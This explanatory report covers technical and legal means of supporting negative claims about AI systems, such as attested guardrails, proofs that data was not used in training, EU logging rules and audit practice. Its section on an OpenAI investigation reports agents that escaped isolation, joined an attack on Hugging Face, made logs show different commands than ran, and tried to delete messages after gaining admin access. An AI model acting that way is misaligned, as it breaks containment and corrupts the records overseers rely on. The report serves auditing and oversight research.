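Attestation can show that a particular check ran. A *guardrail* is software that examines an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule or seem unsafe. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail runs inside a TEE and its code is public. The developer loads a private agent, whose inputs and outputs must pass through the guardrail. With each reply, the hardware can sign an attestation that includes the guardrail program's measurement and a hash of the input and reply.

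A user who checks the attestation learns that the published guardrail handled that reply, and the user doesn't need to see the developer's agent to do so. In tests on AWS Nitro Enclaves, verification failed every time Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply.

Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. Jin and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for a chatbot. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because the TEE needed more memory.

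They also warn that the result is not proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested, a language model that looks for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can study the public code and design an agent that gets around the guardrail. If the agent can run its own commands inside the TEE, it may bypass the guardrail entirely.

To support a claim about tool calls, a small program that checks each call's arguments against the permissions granted would be more useful than a model that estimates whether content is safe. The design allows a guardrail to check tool calls, but Jin and colleagues tested only guardrails for unsafe content and factual errors. Attestation also has its usual limits, since an operator could run unattested copies of the agent or use attacks that require possession of the hardware.

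*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an IETF draft, takes a similar approach to individual model replies. It defines a signed receipt that contains hashes of the model, the request and the response. The draft is one person's proposal and expires in January 2027 unless renewed. Each receipt covers one reply, and the draft states that a set of receipts does not show that none are missing. The receipts are numbered, but the numbering restarts whenever the software does, and compromised software can choose any number. The draft does not include a log of tool calls, though a later version may add one.

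All three remedies can produce strong evidence about the calls they cover. Only the gateway can also provide evidence that the agent made no other calls, and only if the agent could not bypass it.

### What investigators could establish at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to communicate. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the researchers found and how far they could rely on it.

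The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The records were incomplete, but they were enough to refute a claim that the agents were isolated.

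Determining how much was missing was harder. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, but covered only a little over 90% of that activity because most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions. This is the same method as comparing an agent's log with a gateway's, except that both sets of records came from the company under investigation.

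The comparison could not measure communication that appeared in neither set. The researchers found signs that agents had also exchanged information elsewhere. They thought this was only a small share of the traffic, but even a small share would disprove a claim that no other agents were involved.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the log show a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they violate the assumption in Zhao and colleagues' proofs that the audited party never records an action it did not take.

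The researchers also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages. According to OpenAI, by 19 July, the day before it copied the messages for the investigation, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR saw agents try to delete messages but did not see any succeed, and considered serious tampering unlikely. The researchers had no transcripts from the later break-in, which was outside the scope OpenAI had set.

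OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted was harder to check. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare them with.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an OpenAI model, and other copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

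## Can a developer show that a model was not trained on certain data?

Suppose a novelist suspects that an AI company trained a language model on one of her books, and the company denies it. Anyone can query the finished model, and an auditor with enough authority can also demand records of the training run. Querying the model can sometimes prove that the company used the book, but it can't prove that the company didn't. A developer that wants to support a denial therefore has to collect evidence during training.

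### Tests on the finished model

A language model usually predicts a text better if it was trained on that text. *Membership inference* is a statistical test that uses this tendency to guess whether a text was in a model's training data. The tester measures the model's *loss* on the text, a number that is lower when the model predicts the text better. If the loss is below some threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on the text.

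A model can have a low loss on a novel it was not trained on. The novel may be full of stock phrases, which are easy to predict, or the training data may include reviews that quote its best lines. The novelist therefore has to show that the loss would rarely be so low if the company had not used the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can show this for a large commercial model.

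They imagine a developer that has collected a dataset containing the item *x* and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove *x* before training the model *f*. The test's false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | the developer removed x],

where T is the quantity measured, such as the loss, and S is the range of values that leads to an accusation. To estimate this rate, the tester would have to train many models on the same data without *x*. Outsiders don't know what the rest of the data is or exactly how the developer trained the model, and each new model would cost a fortune.

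Researchers have tried to estimate the rate using only the existing model. One approach measures the loss on texts newer than the model, which the developer can't have used. But new texts differ from old ones in other ways, such as the events they mention, so a gap in the loss may only reflect their dates. Another approach compares a published book with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a book changes what other people write. A model may have learned the published version's phrases from reviews, even if the developer never used the book.

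Even a perfectly matched set of comparison texts would not be enough. Suppose half of all training runs without *x* produce a model with a loss of 0 on *x*, and the other half produce a model with a loss of 1. On every other unseen text, the loss is always 1. A tester who accuses the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 will find no false alarms among the comparison texts, but will falsely accuse half of the models trained without *x*.

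### Proofs that a developer used the data

An author or publisher can avoid this problem by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Such a planted item is a *canary*. The publisher later ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the developer did not use the article, the real number has no reason to rank above the others, so the chance that it comes in the top *k* is

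FPR ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of possibilities. With N = 10^9, a real number in the top 1,000 would be a coincidence at most once in a million times. The publisher doesn't need to train any models, because its own random choice supplies the probability. The result shows that the text reached the training data, though perhaps through a copy on another website.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can spread a hidden statistical pattern, called a *watermark*, through the text and later test whether the model has learned it. Or someone may get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would almost never happen by chance.

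All of these methods limit the risk of a false accusation. To clear a developer, an auditor needs to know how often the test would miss a book that the developer did use. Estimating that rate means training many models *with* the book, which is just as impractical. The test could miss a book because the model learned from it without memorizing its canary, or because the developer stripped out odd strings of digits before training.

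A canary test can give much stronger evidence that a developer used certain data than that it did not. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a canary scheme called SIGIL and evaluates it in 36,000 simulated trials, not on real models. In one setting, with a false-positive rate of 1%, a positive result favours the conclusion that the developer used the data by 73 to 1. If that ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, the test detects 73% of the cases in which the developer used the data and misses 27%. A negative result then favours the conclusion that the developer did not use the data by only 0.99 ÷ 0.27, or less than 4 to 1.

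### Different data can lead to the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different data can produce the same model weights. An auditor who inspects the weights, rather than only the model's answers, may therefore still be unable to tell which data it was trained on.

Developers train a model on a small *batch* of examples at a time and adjust the weights after each batch. In the simplest method, the update is

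w_(t+1) = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ g(w_t, x_i),

where w_t stands for the weights after *t* steps, *b* is the number of examples in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient g(w_t, x_i) describes how example x_i would change the weights. Only the average of the gradients matters, and different numbers can have the same average, as 2 and 4 do with 1 and 5. A developer that trained on the novel could search for other passages with nearly the same average gradient and list them in its records in place of the novel. The weights in the records would stay as they were. This is *forging*.

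Thudi and colleagues were thinking of people who use European privacy law to have their data removed from a model. A company could leave the model unchanged and forge its records to claim that it had complied. They conclude that even a record of the weights at every step can't formally prove that certain data was absent. An auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm, and the developer has to choose one that allows such a check.

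A forged batch doesn't produce exactly the same update as the real one, so an auditor who repeats the training step will find a small error. Rounding causes small errors in honest records too, so a forgery succeeds if its error is no larger than those. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both kinds of error on small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. They compared three number formats: float32, which uses 32 bits per number, and float16 and bfloat16, which use 16. Bfloat16 is the least precise of the three.

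| Examples replaced | Number format | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32, float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example in the batch | float32, float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same size to 10 times larger |

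Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed auditor would catch the existing attacks. The last row is the least reassuring for the novelist, because a developer hiding one book has to replace only a few examples per batch, and developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16. The developer would still have to successfully forge every step that used the book. Forgery is hardest early in training, when the model's loss on each example is high and no other example is a close substitute.

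The auditor also has to decide how much error to accept. In one of the team's examples, an auditor repeats the training steps of a small image model on one type of graphics card, finds errors of about 10^-8, and sets the limit there. An honest developer that used a different type could produce errors of 10^-6 and fail the check. Raising the limit would let that developer pass, but would also allow a forger larger errors.

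The errors disappeared when the team used the same hardware and software and turned off a setting that lets the computer choose the fastest method for each calculation. An auditor who can require these conditions can reject any mismatch. The forger would then need different data that gives exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding such data is computationally infeasible, but have not proved it.

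### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

These checks assume that the auditor has a record of the training run. *Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and other researchers proposed in 2021, was an early design for such a record. It was meant to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen the model. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end.

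To save effort, the auditor checks only the largest changes, expecting a fake record to contain suspicious jumps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that someone who knows this rule can choose which intervals the auditor checks. They produced fake records that passed the check, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They also found that proving such a scheme secure would require solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

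Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned from the work done to the data used. In their version, *proof-of-training-data*, the developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and the saved weights. To make forging harder, the developer must derive the random seed for training from the data itself:

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_n) ‖ r),

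where d_1 to d_n are the training examples, *r* is a random number that the developer picks, and H is a hash function. The seed *s* determines the model's initial weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later replaces one example in the declared data, the seed changes, and the saved weights no longer fit the initial weights or the order that it produces.

The auditor also tests whether the model learned from the declared data at the declared time. For an example *d* and saved weights W, Choi and colleagues calculate

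M(d, W) = (average loss on text held back from training) − (loss on d).

In tests on GPT-2 and on models with up to 1 billion parameters, M was highest on average just after the model trained on *d*, then faded. If a developer invents a set of saved weights, this peak is missing. Testing 1% of the examples requires about 1.3% as much computing power as training, not counting any intervals the auditor repeats.

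This is good evidence that the developer used the declared data. But the novelist wants to know about *undeclared* data, and the auditor can't calculate M for examples nobody has disclosed. An auditor who already suspects a certain novel could look for a sudden drop in the model's loss on it. A drop would be a reason to repeat that training interval, but finding no drop would prove little, because scores for seen and unseen text can overlap.

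Repeating a training interval can expose undeclared data directly. In one experiment, the team secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one of 18 intervals, and repeating that interval revealed the difference. But a developer that adds a modest amount of data in only a few intervals would probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own output, because that data doesn't exist when training starts.

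Later schemes also repeat a sample of the training. *OVIG* (2026) proposes checking 5% or 10% of the intervals and requiring the developer to put down a deposit. The deposit makes cheating less profitable, but the novelist can't use it to find out whether the developer cheated.

### Training Witnesses

The most direct attempt to support a claim of exclusion appeared in September 2026. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that records every training step and lets others ask whether a given text was in the data. It has three parties:

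- The *trainer* runs the training and may try to cheat.
- The *prover* is a program on the trainer's machines that keeps the record. Most of it may collude with the trainer, but a small part must stay honest.
- The *verifier* checks the record. This could be an auditor, and it needs the model's initial weights.

At each training step, the prover does the following:

1. It hashes the batch of data. It also records a short *sketch* of the weights and a hash of the optimizer's state, meaning the running values that the training algorithm keeps between steps.
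2. After the trainer has computed the update, the prover records the new weights and state in the same way.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from these records, the earlier chain and a nonce. The number selects about 1% of steps for a check.
4. If it selects this step, the prover repeats the update from the saved state and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one. Each signing key works for a single step.

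The trainer has to commit to the data and result of each step before anyone knows whether the prover will check it, so the trainer can't behave honestly only in the steps that get checked.

Copying and hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the resulting sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves the sketch intact must alter more than a few of them. They also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen texts while keeping the same sketch. Every attempt that meaningfully changed the model's behaviour was either detected by the sketch or badly damaged the model's performance on its training data.

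#### Asking whether a text was in the data

To answer questions about a text, the prover also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in the data:

h = t_1·a^(L−1) + t_2·a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p),

where t_1 to t_L are the tokens as numbers, *a* is a fixed base and *p* is a large prime. The auditor calculates the same hashes for the novel and searches the record for them. If there is no match, no declared batch contained L consecutive tokens from the novel.

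Liu and Sharma also run a public website that stores these hashes in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table that can report a false match but never misses a real one. A result of no match is therefore reliable, as a claim of exclusion requires. However, the system guards against false claims of exclusion only if the developer gives the verifier access to its training data, and not if it releases only the finished model.

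#### Cost and detection

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from training on two GPUs, where the prover can do much of its work while the GPUs exchange data. The verifier can check the record as it arrives, on one processor core.

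With 1% of steps checked, the system almost always detected harmful changes to the data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. But much smaller amounts can make a claim that certain data was not used false. The arithmetic is the same as for the samples in a SOC 2 audit. If 460 steps used undeclared data, the chance of checking at least one of them is 99%. It falls to 63% for 100 steps and to 1% for a single step. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 130,000 tokens, and each batch in Choi's GPT-2 experiments held 491,520, so a developer could train on the whole book in one step and go undetected 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma estimate that a cheat would need about 100 full training runs to pass by luck. That is true for someone with about 460 false steps, but a developer with only one would usually pass the first time. Checking every step would solve the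 problem but would require doing the training twice.

#### What the verifier has to trust

The honest part of the prover holds the secret keys, but it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect it with obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its owner can't easily understand it or extract its secrets. They assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify this program. Their security proof assumes a stronger cryptographic link, which they replaced with obfuscation for speed. The verifier is in much the same position as an auditor who relies on a TEE in the operator's building, but has no hardware protection against the machine's owner. A TEE could also attest to the training data, as PAL\*M does, but this approach has the same weaknesses as TEEs.

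The verifier also has to register every attempt at training. Otherwise, a trainer could repeat a dishonest run until none of the checks happened to cover a false step, and then submit only that run. The training code must be short, because a trainer could hide the excluded text in a long program.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The developer could use one to prove that a committed dataset produced a committed model while keeping both hidden from the auditor.

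The developer first rewrites the training as a huge set of equations between whole numbers, then has to convince the auditor that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Many of the equations are sums with an enormous number of terms, because computers multiply matrices by adding up many products. In the *sumcheck* protocol, the auditor checks such a sum by sending a random challenge in each round, and each answer halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and the auditor will almost certainly catch a developer that starts with a false total.

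*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that could help a developer show that certain data was not used in training. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The auditor can later choose any calculation on the committed data, such as a search for the novel, and the developer proves that it ran the calculation correctly.

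A developer can use a standard method to prove that something is missing from a committed list. It sorts the hashes of all its documents before committing to them. To show that a certain hash is absent, it reveals two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger than the missing hash. If the list is in order, nothing can lie between them. This takes much less computation than proving that the model was produced from the listed documents.

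#### Current costs

Proofs are slow partly because they replace the fast, approximate arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, and because they have to account for every intermediate value. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

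The table gives the reported resource use of four systems. Kaizen proves ordinary training steps. VeriLoRA proves steps of *LoRA* fine-tuning, which adds a small set of new weights to a finished model and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also links each step to a committed dataset, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists its model size as not reported. Although the fourth system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has "proof of training" in its name, it proves something different.

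| System | What it proves | Model | Time for each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on committed data | Size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters; 13 billion | 41 to 59 seconds; 131 seconds |

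A VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it covers. For a run of 1,000 steps, the proofs would take between 34 and 69 hours on one GPU, which a company might accept in an important case. But they would cover only the fine-tuning, and the novel could be in the data used to train the original model. None of the systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares can prove the full training of a large language model.

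The developer may also object to what these proofs disclose. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model but not the training method, which is often a trade secret.

#### Proofs about the finished model

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor picks some texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. The auditor could pick a page of the novel, and a low loss would suggest that the model had memorized it. This is membership inference with a guarantee that the developer calculated the loss correctly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) includes a case study of another membership test in zero knowledge. In both cases, the proof removes the risk of a false calculation, but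 the test's error rates remain unknown.

Liang's protocol makes the developer commit to the model before seeing the auditor's texts. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows why this order matters. It examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to a developer that knew the audit data before committing to its model. Such a developer can design its training data so that honest training produces a model that passes the audit and misbehaves elsewhere. In one experiment, a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, but the certificate covered only the audit data.

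The schemes certified accuracy, fairness or privacy, but none certified that data had been excluded from training. The order of events would matter for certifying exclusion too. If a developer knows which documents the auditor will search for, or can easily guess, as in a dispute over a famous novel, it can reword them before committing to its dataset.

### What an exact match misses

A proof that the novel is absent from a dataset does not rule out texts derived from it. If the auditor searches for matches of 50 consecutive tokens, a developer can avoid any match by changing every 50th token, which a reader would hardly notice. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies but also more coincidental matches, since unrelated books share many common phrases.

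A translation shares almost no token sequences with the original. The auditor can search for published translations, but not for one the developer made privately with its own model. In principle, the auditor could request a ZkAudit calculation that compares meanings instead of exact words. Someone would then have to decide how much similarity counts as a match, and a novel with a conventional plot would resemble many others.

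Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, which is text that another model has written. If that other model learned from the novel, its text can include the plot, the characters and the style without repeating a sentence. To rule this out, the developer would also need evidence about the other model's training data. If another company owns that model, the developer may have no way to get that evidence.

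The model may also have learned from the novel in an earlier training run. Training Witnesses ties its record to the initial weights that the verifier holds, but those weights could come from a model that had already been trained on the novel. The proof would then be correct for every recorded step but omit the earlier training. For a model trained from scratch, the developer can rule this out by generating the initial weights from a seed that anyone can check, as Choi and colleagues require. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor needs a chain of proofs, as with PAL\*M.

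Formal work on training proofs usually does not address such questions. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), for example, states that its threat model does not include a provider that can freely choose or forge the committed dataset. That is reasonable when assessing a model's performance, but in a dispute over whether data was excluded from training, the novelist suspects the provider's choice of dataset.

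An operator can still make a narrower claim that an auditor can check, such as "no document in this dataset shares 50 consecutive tokens with the novel".

### The FrontierMath agreement

Developers who promise not to train on certain data usually offer little evidence, as a dispute over FrontierMath shows. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. It then became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the work on the problems.

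In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Outsiders had no public record of o3's training that would let them check whether OpenAI had kept this promise, and no public evidence showed that OpenAI had broken it.

Epoch AI did have one useful safeguard, a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. If Epoch AI chose these problems at random, they would work much like a canary. If a model did far better on the problems OpenAI held than on the hidden ones, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had used the problems it held. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that it had not, because training on those problems might also have taught the model methods that helped with the hidden ones.

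The promise also covered only training. A developer can use test problems to choose between several versions of a model without training any version on them. The chosen version's score may then be too high, even though it was never trained on the test.

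## What do regulators and courts accept as evidence today?

Laws on AI mostly require companies to keep records, publish summaries and answer investigators truthfully. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on training data requires a developer to prove that it left a certain book out of its training set, or that its agent made no unauthorized tool calls. When such claims are disputed, regulators and courts rely mainly on company documents, sworn statements and searches of company systems. If this evidence doesn't settle the dispute, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

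### The EU's logging duty

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. People must be able to use the logs to identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control, and Annex I lists EU laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices.

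As of December 2026, no operator has to keep logs under Article 12 yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

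Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a given claim. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as one that compares faces in street-camera footage with a police database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. It doesn't have to show input that led to no match, so a fully compliant log may not show whether the system ever scanned a particular person's face.

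Other articles of the Act require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An auditor who asks in October about an event in March may find that the operator has lawfully deleted the record. Article 12 also doesn't require anyone independent of the operator to write the log or hold a copy.

### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a summary of their training data. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when it began.

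The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what developers report about their training data. A developer names the large public datasets it used and describes its other sources. It also lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

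The novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book can't look it up in such a summary, because developers don't have to list individual works. If a website with a copy of the book is missing from the list of domains, it may be among the 90% that the developer left out. Developers who obtained a private dataset from a third party, without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, have to name it only if its use is already publicly known. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

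The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission says the Office will not check "whether specific content has been used or not". A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary can still contain a negative claim. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose whether they trained a model on data from people's use of their products, including conversations with their AI models. A developer that answers "no" is publicly claiming that it used none of this data for training, but it doesn't have to publish any evidence.

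California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of its training datasets. Among other things, the summary must say where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law does not require the developer to support the summary with records or let an outsider check it.

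These laws do make it easier to refute a company's claims. If a company has publicly denied using customers' conversations, a single authenticated document from its training team could show that the denial was false. Without the public denial, the company could have said that it never made any promise on the subject.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a developer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the Office can also evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks, which come with the most capable models.

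*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, to demand the source code, the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they share owners or staff with the developer and whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months.

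The Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. This keeps the developer from learning the tests, but it leaves a gap in the developer's record. An auditor who later checks a claim about the same period would have to account for that gap.

The regulation's list of things to inspect does not mention training data. An auditor who has the weights still can't rule out that the developer trained on a particular novel. The Office would have to request the data separately, as information.

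The Office has broader powers over some finished products. These are AI systems, such as chatbots, whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include medical devices and other Annex I products. The July 2026 amendment lets officials inspect these companies remotely or on site, copy their data, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also appoint independent auditors and order a company to keep all documents and data needed for an investigation.

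An order to keep data is useful only if it arrives before the company deletes the relevant records. The power to enter premises applies only within the EU, while many AI companies have their main offices and data centres elsewhere. For a server in the United States, the Office would have to rely on a remote inspection or on what the company sends.

Under the amendment, a company can also be fined for giving an incorrect or misleading answer during an investigation of one of these products. It may decline to answer a simple request for information, but if the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to tell the truth, but the Office still has to discover that an answer was false.

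The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who saw a forbidden dataset in use could refute a company's denial even if the company's logs did not record that use.

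### A legal duty that data reached nobody else

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the July 2026 amendment added, does make a negative claim a condition of acting lawfully. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias in an AI system. One condition is that the data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Companies must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

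The first condition covers both egress and access by outsiders. Article 4a requires strict controls and documentation of who had access to the data. It does not require an independent record or evidence that the documentation is complete.

These conditions apply on top of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules. A regulator that finds the company's records inadequate can hold this against the company without first proving that data leaked. The company can therefore lose even if the evidence leaves the claim "undecidable", the term Zhao and colleagues use.

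### Drafts on logging and documentation

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for the AI Act, authorities presume that the company meets the matching legal requirement. Two projects deal with logging for AI systems, the international project ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight.

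Zhao and colleagues reviewed the guidance available in September 2026. The drafts they could read describe what a system should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim. NIST's draft AI 300-1 covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to future work. An operator could follow it and still have no document describing the approval step that stops its agent from sending an email. Another NIST draft on evaluating AI, AI 200-2, warns that benchmarks often measure a substitute for the quality people care about.

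The IETF draft on agents' identities comes closer to what an auditor needs. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven fields. These include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments, which an auditor needs to compare the call with the permission the agent was granted. OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, does ask operators to log the arguments in its guidance.

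### How auditors reach reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have dealt with missing records for much longer. A company may leave a debt out of its books to look healthier than it is. To find such debts, auditors ask suppliers to confirm what they are owed, check whether payments made after year-end settled older bills, and look for gaps in numbered delivery notes.

An auditor of an AI system could use some of the same methods. A cloud company usually bills its customers for outgoing traffic, and a model supplier bills for usage. If the bill shows far more traffic than the operator's log, the log is probably incomplete. But this check would miss a file that an employee copied to a disk, because nobody bills for the copy, whereas an unrecorded debt usually has a creditor who will eventually ask for the money.

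After these tests, an auditor gives an opinion with *reasonable assurance*, which international auditing standards define as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Textbooks often express the remaining risk as

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk.

A material misstatement is an error large enough to influence the people who use the accounts, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss such an error. If there is a 40% chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the detection risk is 10%, there is a 4% chance that the accounts contain one and the auditor misses it. An auditor who considers the company more likely to have made errors has to test more to lower the detection risk.

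A cheaper engagement gives *limited assurance*. The auditor does less work and typically reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. How strongly this supports a negative claim depends on how well the auditor searched.

The larger difference is materiality. An auditor can approve accounts that omit a small debt, but the claim that no data left is false if any data did. An assurance report could still support a claim with an explicit tolerance, such as "fewer than one message in 10,000 went to an unapproved address".

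Auditors also ask managers to sign a letter confirming that they have disclosed everything relevant. Under auditing standards, this letter is necessary but never sufficient evidence. Regulators have sometimes had little other evidence to rely on.

### TikTok's servers in China

Attestation and cryptographic proofs played no reported part in deciding any of the five disputes below. In the first, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) investigated whether TikTok had unlawfully transferred European users' data to China. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store this data on servers in China. In April 2025, it admitted that this was wrong, having discovered in February that some of the data had been stored there.

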